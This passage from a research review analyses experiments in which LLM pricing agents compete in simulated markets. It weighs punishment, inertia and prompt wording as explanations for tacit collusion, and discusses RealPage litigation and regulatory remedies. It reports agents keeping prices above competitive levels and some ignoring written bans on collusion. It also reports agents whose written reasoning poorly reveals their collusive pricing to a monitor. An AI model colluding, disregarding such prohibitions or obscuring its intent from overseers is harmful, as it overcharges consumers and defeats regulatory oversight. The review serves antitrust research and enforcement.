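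A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements that will pay renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The renters had brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Other litigation continues. A group of states has argued that RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department doesn't resolve their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The District of Columbia is also suing, but a judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

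The experiment supports the settlement less directly than Keppo and colleagues suggest, because the two restrict different information. The uninformed agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, but landlords can usually find out what rent their competitors are asking. In a later judgment from the same litigation, the US Department of Justice treats the asking price that a landlord gives to any genuine prospective renter as public data. The settlement therefore leaves landlords with much of the information that the uninformed agent lacked, while restricting other information, such as the details of competitors' current leases, that was not part of the experiment.

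The settlement also applies to all of RealPage's clients, whereas Keppo and colleagues hid prices from only one seller. Bichler and colleagues' experiment is a better comparison because it apparently hid prices from both agents. Hiding them roughly halved price elevation on average but left one pair near the monopoly level. GPT-5-mini agents stayed above the monopoly price even after one of them could no longer see the other's prices.

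Each experimental agent also sets its own price independently, whereas RealPage drew on data from many landlords and made recommendations to landlords who competed with each other. A shared program could keep rents high without any landlord watching for cheating, so evidence about monitoring between separate agents isn't enough to predict what such a program would do. The restrictions on features that align prices address this risk more directly than the data rules do.

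Data restrictions can also have side effects. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that rental transactions reveal what tenants will pay as well as what competitors charge. They cite Bimpikis and colleagues (2024), who show that limiting firms' access to consumer data can harm consumers when firms compete. The simulated markets can't show this trade-off, because demand never changes and each seller charges every customer the same price.

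Keppo and colleagues also suggest that ordinary differences in market intelligence may protect buyers from collusion, but their DeepSeek results give reason to doubt that such differences would last. In the run described above, the informed agent earned 0.277 per period and the uninformed one 0.248, compared with about 0.327 each when both could see prices. The uninformed firm would profit from buying the data, and its better-informed rival would profit even from giving the data away. Competitors in that position have a strong incentive to set up an information exchange, so antitrust authorities have good reason to watch for one.

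With GPT-5-mini, the incentive is reversed. Two informed agents earned about 0.239 each, while the stopping rule implies that each firm in the mixed pair earned between about 0.27 and 0.37. Both firms would earn less if they shared their prices, and their customers would pay more.

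## What keeps LLM agents' prices high

In the theory, patience and information matter only because they make punishment effective. Keppo and colleagues' experiments do not show whether punishment or something else kept their agents' prices high. To find out, researchers need to know how agents respond when a rival undercuts them, and whether the prospect of such a response deters agents from undercutting.

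### Editing the agents' plans

Fish and colleagues looked for such an effect in the plans agents write for themselves. In their main experiment, pairs of GPT-4 agents competed in the standard logit duopoly, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Prompt P1 included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and P2 included a statement that the cheaper seller usually sells more. P2 agents charged 1.69 on average and earned 0.286 per period, a collusion index of about 0.55. P1 agents charged considerably more, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and earned close to the monopoly profit.

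GPT-5.2, a newer model, behaved similarly. When the researchers repeated the P1 experiment with it in February 2026, using a high level of reasoning, the average price was 1.79. Profits averaged 0.272, but two agents that both charged 1.79 would earn 0.325 each, so prices must have differed widely between firms or between runs.

Price wars came up more often in the plans of P1 agents. To test whether this concern raises prices, the researchers used a method they call implantation:

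1. They split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and picked out the 239 that mentioned a price war. A program that compares meanings placed 221 of these closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one.
2. They chose three P1 sentences that clearly expressed avoidance. One advised the agent to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins".
3. They went back to each of periods 2 to 13 in every run and restored the market history as the agent had seen it.
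4. They replaced the agent's plan with one of the three sentences and deleted its insights, which might have contradicted the new plan.
5. They had the model set a price and compared it with the price the agent had originally set in that period.

Over 3,024 such comparisons, the implanted sentences raised the price by 3.9 cents on average, about 9 percent of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The researchers then repeated the procedure with four sentences that recommended undercutting, and the price fell by 3.8 cents. They deleted the insights in both versions, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

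The method shows that an agent's plan affects its next price, but it is weaker evidence that concern about price wars keeps prices high. The implanted sentences advise against cutting prices, so an agent that only follows instructions would also charge more. The test also covers only the first 13 periods, when agents are still searching for a price, and no agent in it faces a rival's price cut.

Sentences about price wars were also rare, at fewer than 3 in every 1,000. Fish and colleagues reply that P1 agents may avoid price wars without mentioning them. Their evidence is that the implanted warnings raised P1 prices by only 2.0 cents, compared with 5.8 cents for P2. But P1 prices were already higher, which left less room for an increase.

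A third prompt gives some reason to doubt that concern about price wars has a strong effect on prices. It resembled P2 but told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. These agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as those of P2 agents, yet the agents charged almost the same price, 1.685 compared with 1.689. The theory doesn't require a lower price, since any δ below 1 fits the instruction. But if concern about price wars had a strong effect, more discussion of them should have come with higher prices. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the model consider it more, which offset the instruction to discount it.

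### How strongly agents respond to a price cut

The same researchers also estimated how agents responded to each other's prices after period 100. For P1 agents, the result was

price = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price

When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a P1 agent charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and the effect roughly halved in each period after that. This is consistent with mild punishment, but also with agents partly copying each other's prices.

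Either way, the response is too small to deter undercutting. Suppose a firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period. By this equation, its rival charges 2.7 cents less in the next period, then 1.3 cents less, and so on. At a δ of 0.95, these reductions cost the firm 0.024 in later profit, about a third of the 0.074 it gained from the cut. This calculation, like the other profit calculations below, is this report's own. It applies an average response to small price changes to a large cut, which might provoke a stronger reaction.

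In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) replicated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same two prompts. P1 again produced higher prices, but this time the P2 agents responded more strongly to their rivals, with a coefficient of 0.165 compared with 0.077 for P1 agents. Both types changed their prices very slowly, so any response lasted much longer than with GPT-4.

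The same one-period cut from the monopoly price would cost a firm about 0.075 against the P1 agents, almost exactly what it gains, and 0.096 against the P2 agents. By this measure the P2 agents punish undercutting effectively, yet their average price was below the one-shot Nash price. They may just have been matching each other's price cuts. Garra adds that prices settled quickly, so the estimates may mostly reflect periods when prices were changing little.

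### What an 18 percent response means for a rival

Lee recorded what agents did after a "fresh undercut", the first period in which a rival's price was at least a cent lower. The undercuts arose in normal play. His markets had four sellers, which ran the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning off or at the minimum.

| Model | Cut price after a fresh undercut, periods 2–30 | Cut price after a fresh undercut, after period 30 | Texts that mention a price war |
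|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23% | 30% | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 53% |

Claude agents cut their price after 18 percent of undercuts, which is well above their usual rate of change: after the thirtieth period, they changed their price in only 3 percent of all periods. Many of the undercuts were probably tiny. After 59 percent of them, the Claude agent's price was within two cents of its rival's in the next period. Since the agents responded with a cut only 18 percent of the time, their price was that close without a cut in at least 41 percent of cases. They might respond more often to larger undercuts.

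Whether an 18 percent response deters a rival depends on what the response consists of. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each of the four sellers earns 0.201 per period. One that makes the best undercut, to about 1.61, earns 0.355 for a period, a gain of 0.154. Suppose it then returns to 2.05, and each of its three rivals reacts independently with a probability of 18 percent. The chance that at least one reacts is

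1 − 0.82³ = 0.45

With a δ of 0.95, the expected cost of undercutting is as follows.

| What a reaction leads to | Expected later loss | Does a gain of 0.154 make the cut worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Each rival that reacts matches the cut for one period | 0.045 | Yes |
| All firms charge the Nash price for three periods | 0.145 | Yes, barely |
| All firms charge the Nash price for four periods | 0.189 | No |
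| All firms charge the Nash price for ever | 1.02 | No |

Responding 18 percent of the time is therefore enough to deter undercutting if each response starts a price war of at least four periods. The actual responses seem to have been much milder. After period 30, a Claude agent whose cheapest rival was 10 cents below it lowered its own price by an average of 0.2 cents, and a Gemini agent by 0.5 cents. If the agents responded to a large cut in the same way, a seller would have profited from making one.

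Retaliation can also come too late to matter. In one winner-takes-all run by Bichler and colleagues, an LLM agent faced a conventional learning program that priced one or two steps below it. The agent kept its price high for about 200 periods before lowering it, and both prices then fell to about 0.19. By then the program had made most of its gains, and it earned 71 percent of the profit over the whole run. At a δ of 0.95, a loss that begins 200 periods from now has almost no present value.

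### Markets that froze at their opening price

In Lee's experiment, Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, in 220 cases each. Prices usually fell over the next 10 to 30 periods and then levelled off. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, prices stayed at 3.00.

Fear of punishment can't easily explain why the agents kept their prices at 3.00. At that price, each firm earned 0.034 per period, 42 percent of the Nash profit of 0.0815. A single firm could have earned 0.54, about 16 times as much, by cutting its price to 1.79. Even if its rivals had then charged the Nash price forever, it would have earned more than before. Only a price war below the Nash price could have deterred it, and the runs show no sign that the agents would have started one to protect such low profits. More likely, they had stopped trying other prices.

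The other 16 all-Gemini markets are harder to interpret. Prices there also settled early and then barely moved, which could reflect either inertia or fear of retaliation. Inertia around the opening price can't be the whole explanation, because the agents lowered their prices at first. They may have followed each other's cuts until nobody cut further, then left prices alone. Dictating a different first price would test the role of inertia. If the final price moved with it, inertia would explain much of the price level.

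### Four explanations and a forced price cut

A forced price cut would help distinguish punishment and inertia from two other explanations. One is that agents avoid cutting prices because they expect a price war, whether or not their rivals would retaliate. The other is that the model repeats standard pricing advice from its training data, such as "avoid price wars" or "match your competitor". Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that public documents on antitrust, including papers like their own, influence the agents, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output to particular training documents.

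| Explanation | What the rival does after a forced cut | Does the cut pay? | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Lowers its price enough to hurt, then returns | No | Hide the cut from the rival, and its response should disappear |
| Expected price war | Does little, since it wants to avoid a price war too | Yes | Show an agent that cuts go unpunished, and it should start undercutting |
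| Inertia around the opening price | Keeps its price | Yes | Dictate a new opening price, and the final price should follow |
| Textbook advice | Follows a familiar rule, such as matching the cut | Depends on the rule | Present the same payoffs as an unfamiliar task, and the response should change |

An agent that wants to avoid a price war has a reason not to undercut its rival, but also a reason not to retaliate when its rival undercuts it. If both agents behave like this, each holds its price because it expects retaliation that the other would never carry out. Prices can stay high, but only until one agent tries undercutting and notices that the other doesn't retaliate.

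*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* describes a suitable test for LLM agents. At three points in each session, the researchers copy the market and both agents. In one copy, they make one firm cut its price, either to its best response or by 10 percent. They let both copies run for up to six periods with the same random seeds, so that differences between them come from the cut. They count the rival's response as punishment only if it is statistically significant and makes the cut unprofitable. If the response is significant but the best-response cut is still profitable, they call it weak.

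Six periods is long enough to detect most punishments that would be effective in a duopoly. If the rival were certain to respond with the Nash price for just one period, and the undercutter's best reply were to do the same, the undercutter would lose 0.109, more than the 0.074 it had gained by undercutting. By this standard, the GPT-4 agents' average response would be weak, unlike the punishments that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs learned.

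Researchers should force one agent to raise its price as well as cut it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* notes that Epivent and Lambin (2024) found Q-learning programs also start price wars after a rival raises its price, so these programs aren't only punishing cheating. Likewise, an LLM agent that matches its rival's price increases as well as its cuts may be copying prices rather than enforcing an arrangement.

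On current evidence, punishment looks like the weakest of the four explanations for the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini agents. Experiments support the explanation that agents expect price wars, but the measured effect is about 4 cents, far less than the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Inertia best explains the markets where prices froze at 3.00. The textbook explanation is hard to rule out because it can account for almost any response that appears in a textbook, including grim trigger.

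### Do stated reasons match conduct?

Lee and Park compared what agents wrote with how they priced, across nine models. In their duopolies, a separate language model read each agent's reasoning and listed its causal claims, such as the claim that the rival's price affects the agent's own. Lee and Park then tested statistically which variables in the market data helped predict others. The structural match measures how well the two sets of links agree, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

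Their second measure, intent divergence, compares the attitude in an agent's texts with the attitude in its prices. They use keywords to classify each text as cooperative, competitive or neutral. A price counts as cooperative if it is clearly above the rival's last price, competitive if it is clearly below, and neutral otherwise. A divergence of 0 means that each category makes up the same share of the texts as of the prices.

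| Model | Collusion index | Structural match | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

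The two models that colluded most had very different structural match scores. GPT-5 described the links in its market almost perfectly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near the bottom. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between collusion and structural match, but the averages in their table give +0.50. With only nine models, neither figure differs reliably from zero. Their conclusion that a poor match doesn't reveal a colluding agent holds with either figure.

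The collusion scores are probably too high. The paper's appendix gives benchmark profits of 0.183 and 0.316, whereas the standard market yields 0.223 and 0.337. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a score of 1.04 under one prompt, although a score of 1 corresponds to the joint-monopoly profit, the most a pair of firms can earn. This doesn't change the ranking of the models.

Both measures can miss stable collusion. The statistical tests can detect a link between firms only if prices move. In one three-firm run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents wrote about every rival, but their prices showed only one of the six possible links. Agents that really were holding their prices because their rivals held theirs would produce the same result. The intent measure ignores the price level, so it classes two agents that both charge 1.92 in every period as neutral, just like two that both charge 1.47.

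Intent divergence was lowest for the two Claude models, and the more collusive models generally had lower scores. A regulator who read their reasoning might therefore have noticed the cooperation. GPT-5's reasoning was a less reliable guide to its intent, and the open-source models never used cooperative language.

### What the agents see shapes what they write

The information in the prompt also affects how often agents write about their rivals. Bichler and colleagues searched the agents' plans and insights for phrases about rivals, such as retaliation, price wars and undercutting. These phrases appeared in 96 to 99 percent of texts when agents received a period-by-period history with the rival's prices, but in only 3 to 6 percent when they received summaries without those prices. Whether the agent answered with one price or a probability distribution made little difference. The researchers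 checked 66 of the matches and found 58 correct, but didn't estimate how many relevant passages the search missed.

An agent that sees a long list of its rival's prices has more to write about them, which need not mean that it gives retaliation more weight. When only the history was summarised, 82 percent of the texts were about the rival, compared with 45 percent when only the rival's price was hidden. Both changes lowered prices by about the same amount, so the amount of writing about rivals is a poor guide to the price.

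Lee's four models differ in the same way. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 percent of their texts, compared with 4 percent for Claude agents. But markets run entirely by DeepSeek agents captured 24 percent of the gain from monopoly, compared with 79 percent for markets run entirely by Claude agents. DeepSeek agents may have mentioned price wars more often because they were in price wars when they wrote.

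Some of the texts were wrong about the market. The Gemini agents stuck at 3.00 described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave, although leaving would have multiplied a firm's profit by 16. DeepSeek agents called their final prices tacit collusion both when these were between 1.6 and 2.2 and when they were between 1.21 and 1.43, close to the Nash price of 1.33. The agents could have taken such phrases from training text about oligopoly without calculating what undercutting would earn.

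### How much weight quoted reasoning can bear

An agent's plan deserves more weight than its explanation of its behaviour, because the plan becomes part of the next prompt. The implantation experiment confirms that changing the plan changes the price, though the measured effect was small. The plan may not fully explain why the agent chose its price.

Quotations from agents' reasoning can suggest what to test, but a few well-chosen ones can't replace the test, especially when agents use the same language in competitive and collusive markets. Keppo and colleagues drew their explanation of why a myopic agent weakens cooperation from their agents' reasoning, and it still needs to be tested.

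A competition authority has good reason to investigate if it finds a text that openly proposes to keep prices high, but the absence of such a text is much less informative. Lee's GPT-5-nano agents rarely used words related to collusion or cooperation, yet when they ran all four firms, the average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05.

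## Other predictors of LLM prices: model, wording and number of firms

In Lee's four-firm experiment, the average price was 1.51 when DeepSeek's model ran all four firms and 2.62 when OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did. Repeated-game theory would not predict this gap from patience or information, because every agent had the same instruction to maximise long-run profit and the same view of its rivals' past prices. The 1.11 gap is six times the fall in price that Keppo and colleagues produced by making one of two DeepSeek agents myopic.

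### Which model sets the prices

Lee ran each of 11 combinations of the four models 20 times. A run counts as settled if at most five of its last 50 periods contain a price change of more than half a cent.

| Models running the four firms | Average price | Δ | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
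| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One firm each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The gap between the first two models and the other two is too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences need more caution, because Lee collected the runs in two batches a day apart with identical settings, and the mean Δ of the Gemini and GPT market was 0.05 in one and 0.65 in the other.

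Mixing different models in a market did not clearly reduce collusion on average, even though rivals running a different model might be harder to predict. Mean Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference well within the noise. Which models are mixed seems to matter more. Markets that combined Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek were more collusive than the average of the two models on their own, while mixes with Claude but not Gemini were less collusive than the average of their models. Lee's explanation is that Gemini opens with the highest price and stops cutting it at a higher level, so the whole market settles at a higher price. This is plausible, but none of the seven mixing effects survives correction for multiple comparisons in Lee's main test. The drop in collusion in the market with all four models is the best supported, because it passes a second test and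 was almost identical in both batches.

Whether prices settled depended mostly on whether the run included GPT. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also found that mixing providers made little difference, in a different kind of market where two firms chose how much of two goods to produce. Collusion there meant dividing the market so that each firm specialised in one good. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how specialised the firms were and how concentrated production was. Pairs running the same model averaged 2.98, and pairs from different providers 3.22. With 45 runs in each group and a standard deviation of about 1, that gap is close to what chance would produce. The score measures market division, not price,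 so it can't be converted into a Δ.

### The firm that raises the price earns less

Mixing models did affect which firms earned more. When two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. That difference gave DeepSeek a Δ of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four models, but there Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek (0.16 against 0.12). Gemini still earned less than either of them, although it was the model that pulled prices up.

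Near the collusive price, a firm that charges slightly less than its rivals earns more under logit demand, so the order is unsurprising. The more interesting result is that the gap lasted for 150 periods, because Gemini rarely responded to undercutting once prices had settled. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired GPT-4 agents with different prompts. The agent with prompt P1, which leads to higher prices, charged more than its P2 rival and earned less.

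Keppo and colleagues also paired their usual 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek agent with a 14-billion-parameter version. The average price was 1.775, close to the 1.80 for two large models, but prices took 458 rounds to converge instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader because it changed its price less often and wrote about avoiding price wars. In the run they describe, however, the smaller model charged more on average in the first 344 rounds and settled near 1.80, while the larger one settled near 1.75. By the demand formula, the larger model then earned 0.343 per period and the smaller one 0.300. If the leader is the firm that keeps its price high while others undercut it, the smaller model led in this run. Keppo and colleagues didn't test two small models together, so we can't tell whether model size affects the price.

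### An LLM against a Q-learning program

Keppo and colleagues also replaced one DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program that they had first trained against another Q-learning program. In one version the program stopped learning once it met the LLM, and in the other it kept learning. Neither pair converged within 1,000 rounds in any of the ten runs, and the reported prices were 1.506 for the frozen program and 1.583 for the adaptive one.

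Keppo and colleagues conclude from this that combining different algorithms "disrupts coordination entirely". That seems too strong. For runs that didn't converge, they report the lower of the two final prices, so the average of the two must have been higher. Even the lower price in the adaptive pairing was slightly above the 1.576 average of the pairs with unequal information. Yet in their summary they rate collusion as "Low" in the adaptive pairing and "Medium" in the unequal-information pairs. The rating seems to depend on whether prices converged, but buyers pay the price whether or not it is stable.

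The Q-learning program may also have been poorly trained. It tried a random price in period t with probability e^(−0.004t), which means only about 250 random choices in all of its training. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, as in Calvano and colleagues' original programs, its table has 3,375 entries, and it would never have tried most of them at random. The summary of results does not include a price for two of these programs playing each other, so the low prices could be due to poor training rather than to pairing two kinds of algorithm.

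Keppo and colleagues connect the result to a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which margins rose only after both stations in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software. That study compared stations with and without software, so it provides little evidence about rivals using different software.

### A sentence in the prompt

Fish and colleagues' prompts P1 and P2 differ by only a few lines. P2 hints that the cheaper seller usually sells more and invites the agent to try risky or aggressive options. Neither prompt mentions collusion, but the wording affects prices so reliably that *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) labels P1 "Collusive" and P2 "Competitive".

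The hint about cheaper sellers should make no difference to a rational firm that already knows it. When Fish and colleagues asked P1 agents, they consistently agreed that undercutting a competitor sells more, so the hint gave P2 agents no new fact about the market. It may have made undercutting more prominent. P2 also invited agents to take risks, and that may have caused the difference instead.

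A direct instruction can have a far larger effect. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, the price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. The agents could have avoided collusion by charging the competitive price of 1.47, which would have earned each of them about ten times as much. They seem to have taken the instruction as an order to charge as little as possible.

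With this instruction, patience made almost no difference to the price. Two patient agents charged 1.04, two myopic agents 1.03, and a mixed pair 1.05. Without the instruction, making both agents myopic had lowered the price by 1.27. The effect of patience in GPT-5-mini therefore depends on another sentence in the same prompt, which makes it hard to treat δ as a setting with a predictable effect of its own.

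Regulators also can't count on an instruction not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave their agents a written prohibition on collusion and market division, and the average collusion score barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.02. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60, though with 15 runs in each condition this may be chance. The same model cut its prices almost to cost under Keppo and colleagues' prohibition, but showed no sign of colluding less here. Perhaps it didn't regard specialising in one good as collusion. The two prohibitions were also worded differently, and either difference might be enough to explain the contrasting results.

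### Changing the payoffs instead

Garra's September 2026 experiments compare a warning with two measures that change what the agents earn. They use DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the standard duopoly, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and intervention.

| Intervention | Average price with P1 | Average price with P2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| The prompt warns that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 |
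| Damages reduce the profit of firms that overcharge | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| A third seller charges random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The damages rule subtracts a penalty from each firm's profit. The penalty is the firm's accumulated overcharge multiplied by a chance of detection that rises with the market price. Garra never told the agents about the rule, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that they had noticed it. They saw only that high prices earned less than before. This is the best evidence here that LLM agents respond to payoffs and not only to words, although it involves an outside penalty rather than fear of a rival's reaction.

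Garra writes that the damages removed the statistically significant gap between P1 and P2. That result is weak with seven runs per condition, and a gap of 8 cents remained. The P2 price also rose slightly under a rule that penalises only prices above 1.47, which suggests these averages are noisy.

Adding the random seller had the largest effect, but part of that effect is ordinary competition. A third product gives buyers another option, and Garra calculates that this lowers the Nash price for the two LLM firms from 1.47 to 1.38. The agents charged even less. The random seller also ignores the other firms' prices, so they cannot tacitly collude with it.

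Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also got their largest reduction in collusion from penalties. A program monitored each firm's output and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and in rare cases suspensions. The average collusion score fell to 1.82, and the share of severe cases fell from 50 to 6 percent. Their reasoning resembles the theory of collusion, except that the punishment is for colluding. The chance of a sanction multiplied by its size must exceed the gain from dividing the market. However, the agents also received a notice of their status and penalties every round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the text announcing them, a problem Garra avoids by hiding the damages.

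### The number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues ran markets with two, three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents and measured price elevation in all of them against 1.47, the Nash price for two firms. The Nash price falls as sellers are added, so the published figures understate how far prices in the larger markets exceeded the Nash level. In the table, the benchmarks, corrected elevations and Δ are this report's own calculations from the demand formula, and Δ assumes that every firm charged the reported price.

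| Sellers | Reported price | Nash price | Joint-monopoly price | Published elevation | Corrected elevation | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

The correction matters most for five sellers, because five agents charging 1.51 would capture over a third of the gain from monopoly even though the price elevation is only 3 percent. The true average was probably higher, since this market never converged and 1.51 is the lowest final price. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) similarly found average prices 12 to 32 percent above Nash with five GPT-4 firms that chose quantities and investment. The firms chose the most profitable investment in 99.8 percent of decisions, so general incompetence is unlikely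 to explain their high prices.

Keppo and colleagues also treat slow convergence as a sign that collusion gets harder. Some of the delay comes from their definition of convergence, which requires every pair of sellers to keep their prices within 5 percent of each other. The number of comparisons per period rises from one with two sellers to ten with five. Five agents could keep prices well above Nash indefinitely and still fail the test because one of them kept experimenting.

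Three sellers charged more than two, which is the opposite of what the theory would lead one to expect. They also hit the joint-monopoly price exactly. That price satisfies

p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 3q)

where q is each firm's share of customers. At a price of 2, each product is exactly as attractive as buying nothing, so q is one quarter and the right-hand side is 1 + 0.25/0.25, or 2. The agents could not have calculated this, because they never saw the demand formula. They may just have liked the round number. The agent that Keppo and colleagues quote justified 2.00 by saying that it matched what competitors were charging.

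Rescaling prices and costs would test the round-number explanation. If they were all multiplied by 3.2, the monopoly price would be 6.40, and agents drawn to round numbers might settle at 6 or 7 instead. Fish and colleagues routinely rescale prices like this for other reasons. Garra found no significant difference between scales in duopolies, which is some evidence against the explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it this way with three sellers.

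As expected, the price was lower with five sellers than with three. The usual explanation is that with more sellers, each firm has a smaller share to protect and more customers to win by undercutting. The critical discount factor for sustaining the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.49, 0.56 and 0.62 with three, four and five. But all four values are far below the agents' δ of 0.95, so five patient sellers could still sustain that price. The difficulty of finding a common price, or doubts about whether every rival will cooperate, would explain the fall better. Human experiments support this, since cooperation falls in larger groups even when researchers hold the critical discount factor constant.

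### How large are the effects?

The rows below are from Keppo and colleagues' experiments unless another name is given. Each pair of prices comes from the same basic market unless the number of sellers changes. The differences are calculated from unrounded averages.

| What changed | Model | Average price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two patient agents became myopic | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.80 → 1.62 | −0.18 |
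| One of two patient agents became myopic | GPT-5-mini | 2.31 → 2.00 | −0.31 |
| Both agents became myopic | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.80 → 1.47 | −0.33 |
| Both agents became myopic | GPT-5-mini | 2.31 → 1.05 | −1.27 |
| One agent could no longer see its rival's prices | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.80 → 1.58 | −0.22 |
| One agent could no longer see its rival's prices | GPT-5-mini | 2.31 → 2.09 | −0.22 |
| Different model, two patient agents | DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5-mini | 1.80 → 2.31 | +0.51 |
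| Different model, four sellers (Lee) | DeepSeek to GPT-5-nano | 1.51 → 2.62 | +1.11 |
| Smaller version of one agent's model | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.80 → 1.78 | −0.03 |
| Prompt P1 instead of P2 (Garra) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.40 → 1.73 | +0.33 |
| Instruction to avoid tacit collusion | GPT-5-mini | 2.31 → 1.04 | −1.27 |
| Three sellers instead of two | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.80 → 2.00 | +0.20 |
| Five sellers instead of two | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.80 → 1.51 (lowest price) | −0.29 |
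| Frozen Q-learning program replaced one agent | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.80 → 1.51 (lowest price) | −0.30 |
| Adaptive Q-learning program replaced one agent | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.80 → 1.58 (lowest price) | −0.22 |

The rows in this table can't be ranked directly against each other. The Nash price is 10 cents lower with three sellers than with two, and 16 cents lower with five, so those rows combine a change in collusion with a change in the market. Lee's row comes from a market whose monopoly price is 13 cents higher than the duopoly's. The rise of 1.11 doesn't mean that GPT-5-nano colluded more successfully than DeepSeek, since it did worse by profit.

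The size of an effect also depends on how large a change the experimenter makes. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0 covers nearly the whole possible range, and few businesses would ever choose the lower value. Switching to another provider's model, however, is an ordinary purchasing decision. Someone forecasting prices in an LLM duopoly would therefore do better to first find out which model and prompt each firm uses, and then consider the firms' patience, because the effect of patience depends on the model and prompt.

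### Could the theory absorb these variables?

The theory allows patient firms a wide range of prices, so a defender could argue that Lee's results don't contradict it. The model, the prompt and the opening price could each help determine which price the firms reach. On this view, the results show that Claude and DeepSeek reach different equilibria.

The reply is logically sound, but it makes the theory nearly impossible to contradict when agents are patient. The folk theorem allows a price of 1.04 between two sufficiently patient sellers if each deters the other from charging more by threatening to sell below cost. That is an implausible explanation for why GPT-5-mini charged 1.04 after being told not to collude. The theory is equally compatible with a price of 1.80, so it doesn't explain either price.

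It also assumes that the agents are in an equilibrium, where undercutting would be unprofitable. Their weak responses to price cuts suggest that undercutting would often have been profitable. If the price stays high because no agent tries a lower one, the agents have not selected an equilibrium.

A cue can coordinate two players if each expects the other to follow it, as when two people who have lost each other both go to the station clock. Prompt wording may not work this way, because a pricing agent never sees its rival's prompt. In Fish and colleagues' mixed pairs, the P1 agent kept charging more than the P2 agent, which looks more like each agent following its own habit than the two coordinating on an equilibrium.

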